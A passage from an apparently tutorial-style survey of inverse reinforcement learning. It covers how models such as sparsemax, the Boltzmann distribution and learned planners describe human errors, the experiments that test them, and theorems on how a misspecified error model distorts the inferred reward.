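| One best path against 1,000 that are worse by 0.5 | 0.2% | 50% |
| One best path against 1,000 that are worse by 5 | 12.9% | 100% |

Sparsemax limits the effect of crowding, because options that are half a point worse than the best one can't push it below 50%, however many there are. Duplicates are still a problem, though, since listing route B twice would reduce A's probability from 75% to 67%.

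This is the same straight-line rule that gave the safest forecast under the Brier score. Lee and colleagues extend that guarantee to sequences of decisions. The case for sparsemax as a default forecast is therefore much like the case for the exponential, but with squared error in place of log loss.

### The cost of excluding bad routes

With probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%, a single trip on C makes the driver's whole record impossible, the same problem the strictly optimal model had. The observer could make C possible by lowering the cost per minute, but sparsemax gives C a positive probability only if the cost is below one ninth of a point per minute, and A's probability is then never above 55.6%. One trip on C would therefore force a likelihood-based observer to underestimate how often the driver takes A, even if the driver took A on the other 99 of 100 trips.

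Fosgerau, Paulsen and Rasmussen model each traveller's trips as the flow over the road network that minimises the cost of the roads used plus a penalty for concentrating the flow on few roads. The penalty is flat at zero flow, so some roads are never used. Routes compete more strongly the more they overlap, so the model needs neither a list of routes nor a separate correction for similarity. They estimated the costs by linear regression instead of likelihood, using 1,337,096 GPS traces from Greater Copenhagen, after averaging the trips between the same start and end points.

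Averaging makes it hard to use pairs of places with few trips, or to account for differences between travellers. Fosgerau, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data*, therefore developed a method for individual trips. They note that maximum likelihood is not directly available, because a recorded trip may use a road to which the model gives no flow. Their method works as follows:

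1. Start with a guess at the costs and predict the flow for each trip.
2. Adjust the conditions that an optimal flow must meet, using the difference between the predicted flow and the roads the traveller used.
3. Choose new costs that satisfy the adjusted conditions as well as possible.
4. Repeat until the costs stop changing.

If the model's predictions are right on average, the true costs also minimise the average squared distance between the roads people use and the predicted flow. Fosgerau and colleagues don't minimise this distance directly, because that would be slow on a large network, but the distance shows why one unusual trip need not ruin the estimate. A trip on a road with zero predicted flow adds a finite error to the distance instead of making the likelihood zero.

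The same idea makes sparsemax usable for the commuter. Minimising the squared error over the 100 trips gives a penalty of 0.45 points per minute and probabilities of 72.5% for A, 27.5% for B and 0% for C. The probabilities for A and B are close to the record, and the penalty correctly shows that the driver dislikes delay. But the model doesn't account for the five trips on C, and we can't use it to work out how much worse C is than B.

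### What the sparse model's tests show

Lee and colleagues tested their sparse method in imitation programs that, like GAIL, train a classifier instead of using likelihood. In one test, a simulated agent started among four attractive goals and four places to avoid. The programs learned from 300 demonstrations in which an expert headed for different goals. The sparse method learned to reach all the goals, while other programs with the same number of components missed some. The others earned similar average returns because an agent can score well by always going to the same goal.

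The next experiments used four simulated movement tasks with between 4 and 25 demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations increased, the sparse method had the highest average return on three tasks. On the fourth, a walking task, it performed about as well as a version that used the exponential rule.

These results give little support to the idea that people never choose certain actions. The demonstrators were trained programs, and the expert in the test with four goals came from the same family of sparse policies, which favoured the new method. In the movement tasks, the policy was a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. Sparsemax could give some components zero weight, but each remaining component gave every movement a positive probability density. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the method's advantage to Tsallis entropy's tendency to keep the components apart, which helps exploration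 whether or not any action has zero probability.

Excluding absurd routes seems sensible when forecasting traffic on a large network, because the combined probability of millions of them can distort the forecast. Giving routes zero probability is riskier when inferring one person's reward from a short record. The observer has to decide which routes are absurd before knowing what the person wants, and five trips along the river may be the only sign that the person enjoys the view. A common compromise is to keep the exponential model but restrict the routes it covers, as the taxi study did with its "reasonably good paths".

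## How well the model fits human errors

The exponential model makes three claims about people that experiments can test. For the commuter, they are:

1. Costlier mistakes are rarer. The driver takes C less often than B because C wastes more time.
2. Mistakes at different moments are independent, given the state. A driver who took B yesterday is no more likely than before to take it today.
3. People choose equally good options equally often. If a fourth route also took 10 minutes, the driver would use it as often as A.

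To test these claims, researchers need to know what people want without inferring it from their behaviour. The taxi predictions were accurate, but Ziebart and colleagues had fitted the reward to the same drivers' trips, so it could have reflected a shared habit rather than a preference. Games and paid tasks are better tests because the researchers know the goal in advance.

### Large mistakes and small ones

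People seem to avoid the worst mistakes. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people online whether they would stop or accelerate at a traffic light. When one option was much better than the other, people chose it on 93% of trials.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) used far more data, from chess, Go and other games, in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They began with programs that imitate human players. Each chess program was trained on about 10 million online games between players of similar strength. They then added a search, which looks ahead to estimate how good each move is and shifts probability towards the better ones. The table shows how often the human played the move to which the program gave the highest probability.

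| Players | Imitation only | Best amount of search | Most search tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The gains are small but larger than the standard errors, which are about 0.1 points. They support the first claim, because knowing how good a move is helps to predict whether a person will play it, even after a model has learned to imitate people from 10 million games. Predictions for the strongest chess players were best when the search had more weight. Jacob and colleagues take this as a sign that better players plan more deeply and respond to smaller differences in value. But too much search made the predictions worse than imitation alone, so people are some way from pure optimisers.

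The contrast was sharper in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time. Two agents trained purely by reinforcement learning predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of the orders that human players gave. Jacob and colleagues did better with a program that maximises

expected reward − λ × KL(π‖τ)

where π is the program's policy, τ is a policy that imitates people, and λ sets the price of departing from it. The solution is

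π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ)

where u(a) is the expected reward of action a. This is the exponential rule with 1/λ in place of β and a starting tendency τ, which stands for habit. At λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much in play. At λ = 0.001, it was still about 6% better at predicting people than a search with no pull towards human play.

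The plain exponential model has no such habit term, so these results don't test it directly. They don't single out the exponential shape either. In chess and Go, the search in effect penalises the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(τ‖π), and the solution becomes

π(a) = λτ(a) / (c − u(a))

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. For bad moves, this falls roughly as one over the shortfall, which is much slower than an exponential. Jacob and colleagues remark that the exact form of the penalty has not been critical in their applications. The games therefore support the claim that worse moves are rarer, without settling how much rarer.

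### When most people choose the worse option

Kwon and colleagues found a case where the first claim appears to fail. Survey respondents imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. In one version the light turned red 5% of the time, so accelerating cost an average of $25 in tickets and was the better choice. In the other it turned red 95% of the time, and stopping was better.

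Most people stopped in both versions, whether they had eight seconds to decide or no time limit, and whether or not they had information about the odds.

No value of β can reproduce this in the 5% version, because with two options the exponential model never gives the better one a probability below one half. When most people choose the worse option, the model fits best with β at zero, which gives each option a probability of one half. But with β at zero, the model would fit badly on the choices where people were right 93% of the time.

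A second task gave a similar result. People worked with a robot arm to stack cups into one of two towers. The stable tower always earned 20 points. The unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it fell 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most of the 50 people who answered online preferred the stable tower, and ten people who used the real robot built it in 75% of trials. Because the averages differ by only one point, the exponential model predicts that people will often choose the stable tower by mistake, but not in a clear majority of cases.

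Kwon and colleagues replaced the reward with one from *cumulative prospect theory*, a model from behavioural economics that combines the prospect bias described earlier with distorted probabilities. In this theory, people value a gain of R as R raised to a power between 0 and 1, and they overrate small probabilities. The exponential rule then applies to these distorted values. The new model matched people's choices much more closely than the original where most people had chosen the worse option, and about as closely elsewhere.

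That comparison is weaker than it looks because the new model has five extra parameters, and Kwon and colleagues measured its fit on the same choices they had used to set them. Their significance tests also seem to compare 30 random draws of each model's parameters rather than individual people, so the tests can't show how much the result would change with other participants. The laboratory session is better evidence. When the robot used the new model, it predicted that people would build the stable tower and stayed out of their way, and the pairs finished sooner. When it used the exponential model, it often reached for the cup the person wanted.

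Whether these people made a mistake depends on what the points were worth to them. If a gain of R points is worth R^0.9, the stable tower is worth 14.8 and the unstable one averages 0.2 × 65.9 = 13.2, so the stable tower is the better choice and the ordinary exponential model predicts that a majority will choose it. (Overrating the 20% chance of success would make the unstable tower more attractive, so in this task distorted probabilities make the majority harder to explain.) Similarly, a driver may stop at a yellow light because running a red one is dangerous, regardless of the fines described in the survey. The experiments show that people aren't just maximising average points or dollars with random slips, but not whether their caution is an error or a preference. An observer has to decide which it is before choosing a reward function.

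### The same mistake every day

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) question the second claim in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*. They begin with a person who walks to work by a slightly longer route four days in a row. If the observer already knows that the person wants a short walk, the exponential model gives the same forecast for the fifth day as for the first, because in that model the next action depends only on the current state.

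Real people have habits. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore apply the exponential to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π. They call this the *Boltzmann policy distribution*. A person draws one policy and keeps it, so each action is a clue to the later ones, and the observer can use Bayes' rule to work out which policy the person has.

As a small example, suppose that every commuter has a favourite route, takes it on 90% of trips, and takes each of the other two on 5%. The expected returns are −10.3 for a driver who favours A, −11.15 for B and −14.55 for C. With β = 1, the observer starts by believing that 69% of drivers favour A, 30% favour B and 1% favour C. The forecasts for a driver who keeps taking B are:

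| Trips seen so far, all on B | Exponential trajectory model | Boltzmann policy distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 30% |
| 1 | 27% | 80% |
| 4 | 27% | 90% |

The two models' predictions differ more in the order of trips than in their totals. The commuter's counts of 70, 25 and 5 could come from either a driver who chose afresh every morning or one who took B for five weeks and then gave it up.

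Listing every policy is impossible in a real task, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution:

1. A neural network takes the current state and a list of 1,000 random numbers, and outputs action probabilities. Each list of numbers defines one imaginary player.
2. Training rewards the network when its players score well and when they differ from one another.
3. The researchers draw 50,000 imaginary players and record how each one plays.
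4. A second network learns from these recordings to predict a player's next action from everything the player has done so far.

None of these steps uses human data. The researchers tested the result on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The recordings last about three minutes each and cover three kitchen layouts.

The exponential trajectory model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a program trained to imitate other people in the same kitchens. For each kitchen, Laidlaw and Dragan also show a player who makes the same poor move whenever a particular situation recurs. The policy distribution learns to predict that move, while the trajectory model keeps predicting a better one.

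"No better than random" overstates how badly the exponential trajectory model predicts people, as results in Laidlaw and Dragan's appendix show. In most of the recorded moments the players did nothing, so a model can do well just by predicting that they will keep doing nothing. For this reason, a version of the policy distribution that drew its imaginary players at random, without regard to the score, looked almost as good as the real one. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed the idle moments, that version did badly and the trajectory model improved. The policy distribution still predicted people better than the trajectory model did, which still supports the claim that people's errors are consistent.

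The choice of β may also have hurt the ordinary model. Laidlaw and Dragan gave both models the same β, the one with the most randomness that still let the simulated players earn a reasonable score, instead of fitting it to people. Another setting controls how firmly each imaginary player sticks to one action. Making them stick more firmly improved predictions of people in all three kitchens, which is a more direct sign of consistency.

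Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes the simpler change of replacing the constant β with a function β(s) that varies from state to state. This could describe a driver who is careful on the motorway and careless in town. It doesn't help with a driver who keeps repeating one mistake, because the forecast at each junction still doesn't depend on what the driver did there before. And unless β(s) is negative, the best action is at least as probable as any other.

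### Choosing between equally good options

The second and third claims are easy to confuse in an experiment. When Bobu and colleagues offered one group equally short paths to the left and right of an obstacle, the group split almost evenly, as the third claim requires. But it would also have split evenly if half its members always went left and the other half always went right. In that case, the even split would poorly predict the choices of a person who faces the same obstacle every day.

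Laidlaw and Dragan tested their method on a simulated version of this problem. Apple pickers walked around an obstacle to a tree and back, and each took their usual direction between 50% and 100% of the time. The policy distribution's advantage over the trajectory model was largest for pickers who always went the same way. It also did better for those who chose at random, because it learned that none of them turned back halfway, which the trajectory model allows. The simulation shows that the method can detect habits, but not how common habits are in people.

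The game results are also evidence against the third claim. In the Diplomacy formula, two moves with the same expected reward have probabilities in proportion to τ, so if people usually prefer one of them, the program predicts that they will keep preferring it. Optimisers without τ predicted people less well. Some of this may reflect differences in value that the programs failed to detect, since nobody can calculate the exact value of a Diplomacy move.

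### What people expect of each other

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people infer goals from behaviour in roughly the way an IRL program does. In three experiments, people watched animated figures move through simple mazes. They judged a figure's goal while it was still moving, judged its goal afterwards, or predicted what it would do next.

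Baker and colleagues compared these judgements with a model in which each step the figure takes carries a penalty of 1, or √2 if it is diagonal, and better actions are more probable but not certain. The model uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal. They tried several assumptions about goals, including goals that can change on the way and goals that include an errand on the way. A woman who suddenly turns and runs back down the street, for example, may have changed her mind or finished an errand, such as posting a letter. They conclude that people's inferences in these mazes were approximately rational.

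Later studies extend the approach. Ullman, Baker and colleagues found in *Help or Hinder* that a model of this kind was better than one based on simple visual cues at explaining people's judgements about whether one figure was helping or hindering another. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) uses a person's movements to infer what they believe and can see as well as what they want.

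This is evidence about observers, who might expect people to be nearly optimal with occasional slips even if most real errors are habits. That expectation still matters for IRL, because a demonstrator who knows how an observer will interpret a trajectory can choose one accordingly.

### People who are teaching

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested this in two experiments that date from 2016. They compared people who were doing a task with people who were showing someone else how to do it. In their model, the teacher imagines an observer who assumes ordinary, slightly noisy behaviour and uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward. The teacher then favours trajectories that lead this observer to the right answer:

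P(teacher shows τ) ∝ P(observer infers the true reward after seeing τ)^α

where a higher α means a more careful teacher.

Suppose the commuter wants to teach a newcomer that only time matters. The newcomer thinks it equally likely that the commuter also loves the river, as in the earlier river theory, which made C the best route. With α = 1 and β = 1:

| Route | Probability when driving to work | Newcomer's belief in the true reward after seeing it | Probability when teaching |
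|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72.7% | 74.8% | 49.8% |
| B | 26.8% | 74.8% | 49.8% |
| C | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

A and B are equally good evidence against a love of the river, so the teacher is equally willing to show either. An observer who mistook these lessons for ordinary commuting would think B was as good as A.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid with three possible goals. Two of the goals had equally short routes that differed in how clearly they revealed the destination. People who were showing the goal to a partner took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people who were only trying to reach it. The third claim fails when a person has a second purpose that the observer left out of the reward. People showing the goal to a partner also swerved more often on the way to the remaining goal. The model had not predicted this, and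 Ho and colleagues noticed it only when they looked at the paths.

The second experiment, with 58 people, used coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or cost two points, and reaching the goal earned ten. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes and made hardly any costly mistakes. The best-fitting β was 50 for seven of the eight arrangements of safe and dangerous colours, and 25 for the other. (Ho and colleagues fitted the typical participant, so these values hide anyone unusual.)

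The teachers, by contrast, wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and walked in loops. They revisited squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the others. Yet the points won by the two groups did not differ detectably. The detours were wasteful only if extra steps were penalised, and they showed the observer which colours were safe.

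More randomness couldn't explain the detours. Ho and colleagues let β in the ordinary model fall as low as the best fit required, and the teaching model still fitted the teachers' paths better. They also gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL algorithm that didn't account for teaching, and it learned rewards closer to the truth from the teachers' paths. But they had barred the algorithm from giving any colour a positive reward. Without that rule, it might well have given one to a safe colour that teachers circled on.

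### People who are still learning

A learner's mistakes change over time, like those of the commuter described earlier, who tried every route before settling on A. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers. A recommendation system that treats the early choices as settled tastes will get this person's preferences wrong.

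One of their models keeps the exponential rule but applies it to what the learner currently believes:

P(a at time t) ∝ exp(β × R̂ₜ(a))

where R̂ₜ is the learner's estimate of the reward at time t. They assume that the estimate approaches the true reward quickly enough for the average error to shrink to zero.

Suppose a new commuter starts out thinking that all three routes are equally good, and on trip t perceives the gaps between them as 1 − 1/√t times their true size. With β = 1, the probability of taking C is one in three on the first trip, one in 21 on the fourth and one in 128 on the hundredth. Over 100 trips, an experienced driver takes C about 0.5 times on average. The new commuter takes it about 1.7 times, with nearly half of those errors in the first ten trips. The probability of an error therefore changes over time, although each choice follows the exponential rule.

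For this kind of learner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a simple method works if the observer knows β and the sum of the rewards. The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action so far and finds the reward that would produce those frequencies, as we did with the commuter's trips. The learner's early mistakes gradually lose their influence, and the observer's average error shrinks to zero.

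Their other model makes the much weaker assumption that the learner is *no-regret*, meaning that their average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, eventually falls to zero. The observer can predict the best action well just by guessing the learner's latest choice. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the reward itself, for the same reason that a driver who always takes route A doesn't reveal how slow the other routes are.

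These results are all theorems about assumed learners and involve no human participants. People's errors plausibly shrink with practice, but some people stop improving while they are still making mistakes. Neither model covers, for example, a commuter who has one bad morning on route A and then takes route B for years without trying A again.

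## What a wrong model of errors does to the inferred reward

Suppose a driver cares only about time but takes route B every morning because they have never heard of the faster route A. The driver makes no other mistakes. An observer who assumes that all mistakes are random slips has to explain why this one happens every day.

With β = 1 and a cost of one point per minute, the exponential trajectory model gives B a probability of 26.8% on each trip. It treats trips as independent, so ten trips in a row on B have a probability of about 2 in a million. Suppose the observer also considers a bakery theory, in which something on route B is worth two points to the driver. B is then the best route and has a probability of 73%. The table shows how strongly the trips favour the bakery theory over the theory that only time matters:

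| Trips so far, all on B | Observer assumes the driver knows A | Observer knows the driver has not heard of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.02 to 1 |
| 10 | 23,000 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 20 | 5 × 10⁸ to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |

A driver choosing only between B and C would take B 98% of the time for its speed alone, so an observer who knows that the driver is unaware of route A learns almost nothing about whether the driver likes bakeries. An observer who assumes the driver knows about A becomes more confident with every trip in the wrong theory, that the driver takes B for the bakery. An assistant that believed this theory would never mention route A, although telling the driver about it would save a minute a day.

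If minutes are the only feature, the mistake distorts their weight instead. When every recorded trip is on B, the best fit is a penalty of 0.28 points per minute, less than half the 0.60 from the original record. That model predicts half the trips on A and 12% on C, though the driver never takes either. The bakery feature removes this misfit, so an observer has good statistical reasons to add it.

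Here the driver and the observer disagree about which routes are available. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied errors of this kind in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), and Skalse and Abate report that the effects can be catastrophic.

People also tend to underestimate how long tasks take. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably wanted to finish earlier, but a model with only random errors can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the time needed and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can also lead to a wrong inference. An observer who attributes the behaviour to a strong preference for immediate rewards might conclude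 that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

### A planner for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot infer both a person's goals and the person's errors from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R). They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and where every action leads, so collecting more data would not help.

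Their theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof is one line long: let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Every reward function therefore fits every record perfectly if the observer may choose the planner freely. For example, each of these explanations fits the driver who always takes B:

| What the driver wants | How the driver plans |
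|---|---|
| To arrive soon | Picks the best route out of B and C |
| To pass the bakery | Picks the best of all three routes |
| To spend as long as possible on the road | Picks the worst route out of B and C |
| Nothing in particular | Takes B whatever the reward |

Observing the same person in a sufficiently different environment can resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping, but not this one, because a planner can specify what the person does in every environment. Acting cautiously doesn't protect an assistant from high *regret* either, which is the return its policy loses compared with the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

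The last two rows of the table look absurd, and the usual remedy for absurd explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces its planner and its reward function. They argue as follows:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, and this takes very little extra code. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
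2. A few lines of code can turn the policy into an absurd explanation. One has a reward of zero and a planner that always produces the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward.
3. These explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner seek the worst outcome leaves the behaviour unchanged. This also takes very little code, so a sensible explanation is about as simple as its exact opposite.

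Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising only complex rewards favours a reward of zero, and penalising only complex planners favours a reward for doing whatever the person does. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude both explanations, but it would still allow one that uses the first in half the states and the second in the rest.

The argument about simplicity is less conclusive than the theorem. "About as simple" means that the lengths of the explanations differ by at most a constant that depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single digit. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program, so a difference of 20 bits makes one explanation about a million times as probable as another. The proof doesn't show which explanation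 would be shorter.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are considerably more complex than the absurd ones. Their reasons are plausible. For instance, a full account of someone's biases would have to include how much an irrelevant number changes what that person will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Most IRL methods avoid the theorem by fixing the planner in advance, for example as the exponential model with a known β. The resulting rewards may still be right, but the theorem implies that no amount of behaviour could confirm the choice of planner. In the earlier example, a driver with hidden reasons and a driver who makes mistakes take exactly the same trips but need opposite advice.

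### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share *normative assumptions*, their term for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Shah and colleagues consider three such assumptions.

- **The person plans in the same way in similar tasks.** This is not enough alone, because a driver who always seeks the worst outcome also plans consistently.
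- **The person is close to optimal.** This rules out drivers who seek the worst outcome. But it doesn't help to decide whether the driver is ignorant of route A or likes the bakery. If anything it favours the bakery, since a driver who likes the bakery makes no mistake at all.
- **The observer knows what the person wants in some tasks.** Suppose that the driver has to rush an injured passenger to a hospital next to the office. If the driver still takes B, the bakery is probably not the reason, and the observer can reinterpret the ordinary trips. This works only if the driver plans in the same way in an emergency.

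An observer who suspects a particular bias can also include it in the model. Suppose the observer initially assigns a 5% probability to the bakery theory and, independently, a 10% probability to the driver not knowing A. After ten trips on B, the probability of the bakery theory is only 8%. An observer who started with the same 5% but was certain that the driver knew A would put it at 99.9%.

However, this result depends on how much the bakery is worth in the theory. If it is worth ten points instead of two, the theory's probability after the same ten trips rises to 39%. A driver who loves the bakery that much would take B nearly every day, just like a driver who doesn't know A, so the trips barely help the observer tell them apart. The conclusion then depends mostly on the probabilities the observer started with.

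An observer could also assume, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do, that the person learns from experience. But neither of their models fits this driver, who loses a minute every day and never improves.

Evidence other than the person's behaviour can help too. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. If Alice were a program, we could check whether she used the cards or Bob's confidence, as long as we knew what the program's variables meant. This is much harder with a human brain.

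Skalse and Abate suggest combining IRL with other sources of data. The obvious source here is the driver, who could quickly settle the matter by saying whether they knew about route A. The theorem also applies to the driver's answer, since answering is a kind of behaviour, but the assumption that people usually answer such questions honestly is easier to defend than most assumptions about how they plan.

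### Errors that leave the best action unchanged

A wrong model of errors is often harmless if the observer only needs to know the best action. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider an observer with unlimited data who finds a reward that reproduces the person's policy under the assumed model. They work out when this reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, and when it ranks all policies in the same order.

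| Assumed model | When the optimal policies are right | When the whole ranking is right |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential in Q*, the action value without later mistakes | The person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Only the temperature is wrong |
| Strict optimality | Only if the model is exactly right | Never |

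In the first row, the person's errors don't have to follow the exponential formula. If A is the most common route at a single junction, the observer will conclude that A is best, whatever formula produced the other trips. This helps explain why the exponential model can be useful even though people don't follow it exactly.

The condition fails for the driver who never takes A. It also fails for the people at the traffic light in the study by Kwon and colleagues, if those who stopped were making a mistake. Even when the condition holds, the observer may misjudge how much better one route is than another, and so choose wrongly between B and the earlier route D, whose quality varied from day to day.

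No model in the table is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about where actions lead, even if the observer wants only the optimal policies. For example, the driver who has not heard of A plans with a map of two routes, but the observer assumes a map of three. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the result about where actions lead also holds for every model in which behaviour depends only on Q*.

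### When small errors in the model stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a slightly wrong model of a person's behaviour can lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. An observer who sees someone driving at exactly 61.37 miles per hour might infer that this person likes to drive fast, when in fact the driver prefers to go slowly but has a peculiar liking for that one speed. If that liking covers a narrow enough range of speeds, the driver's overall behaviour is almost the same as the model predicts, yet the inferred reward is badly wrong. Hong and colleagues show how to construct such a person for any record in a task with continuous actions, but they consider the case unlikely because the person's quirks have to coincide exactly with the recorded actions.

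Their positive result is a bound on the average squared error in the reward's parameters:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL(true policy ‖ assumed policy)

where θ* is the true reward, θ̃ is the fitted one, and the divergence compares the two policies when both use the true reward. The constant c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. As the reward's parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least c.

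With unlimited data, no model can give the person's actions a higher average log probability than the person's own policy does. The assumed model with the true reward falls short of this maximum by exactly the divergence between the two, so the fitted reward can improve on the true reward's average log probability by at most that amount. As the reward moves away from the fitted one, the average log probability curves downwards at a minimum rate, so this bound also limits how far the true reward can be from the fitted one.

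For the commuter, c is the smallest variance in minutes that the model allows. If the cost of a minute is between 0 and 1, the multiplier 2/c is about 6.6. If the cost can be as high as 5, the multiplier is about 300, because a driver who hates delay that much almost never leaves route A and the curve is nearly flat. The bound is most useful when the model is already close to the truth. For the driver who always takes B, the divergence is 1.3 at a true cost of 1, so even with the smaller multiplier, the bound allows an error of 2.9 in a cost that can only range from 0 to 1.

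Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular biases. If a person's discount factor differs slightly from the one the observer assumes, the bound is proportional to the difference. This bound can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, it allows a divergence of up to 500.

Skalse and Abate had earlier expected that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct optimal policies, but in a 2024 paper they proved that there is no such guarantee. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the rewards are exact opposites. The distance between the learned and true rewards can be 0.5 or more, however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one. The same holds for beliefs about where actions lead.

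Large rewards that cancel out can cause errors of this size. Suppose the driver's discount factor is 0.99 for each stretch of road and the observer assumes 0.98. The observer could add a bonus of 98 points for driving to the fork and a penalty of 100 points on the next stretch. At a discount factor of 0.98, these cancel, so the new reward fits the trips as well as the old one. But an assistant that plans with the correct factor counts the penalty as 99 points, so it undervalues the fork by one point. With a bonus of 9,800 and a penalty of 10,000, the error is 100 points.

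They also prove that almost identical policies can come from almost opposite rewards. With β = 1, a driver who dislikes each minute by 0.001 points takes A on 33.4% of trips, and one who enjoys each minute by the same amount takes it on 33.3%. If the driver really cares this little about time, confusing the two rewards does no harm. But a driver who hates delay and chooses very carelessly would make the same trips, and could lose five minutes a day because of the confusion.

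The two sets of theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward, which excludes bonuses and penalties that cancel out. Skalse and Abate call this assumption unrealistic and also object that two rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues' optimism is reasonable if the observer is sure that only minutes matter, but Skalse and Abate's warning applies if every turn can have its own reward. They acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the remaining rewards must then include the true one.

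Experiments by Hong and colleagues support their optimism in simple cases. In three small grids, an observer inferred the value of a goal from the behaviour of simulated people who underestimated the role of chance or cared too little about the future. In all three, smaller errors in the observer's model of these people led to smaller errors in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who took this for skilled play could easily conclude that the pad was closer than it was. As they mixed more of the imitation program into the observer's model, the model came closer to the human policy and its estimate of the pad's position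 improved. Each of these tests had only one unknown number, though, so one wrong reward value had little chance to compensate for another.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of assuming one. They simulated 12 demonstrators on random 196-square grids, each with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Six demonstrators were an optimal planner, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, and two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. The other six were the same but with Boltzmann noise added to their choices.

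The planner was a neural network whose structure resembles value iteration. Shah and colleagues trained it in two ways, using 8,000 demonstrations each time:

- **With some known rewards.** The network learned how the demonstrator plans from 7,000 grids where it knew the rewards. It then used this to infer the rewards in the other 1,000.
- **Without known rewards.** The network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent. It then adjusted the planner and the rewards together until they fitted the demonstrations.

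For comparison, they trained the same network to assume an optimal or a Boltzmann demonstrator. They also tried an exact planning calculation that assumed nearly optimal behaviour. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an agent earned by planning with the inferred rewards.

| Demonstrator | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner |
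|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% | 97.5% |
| Short-sighted | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
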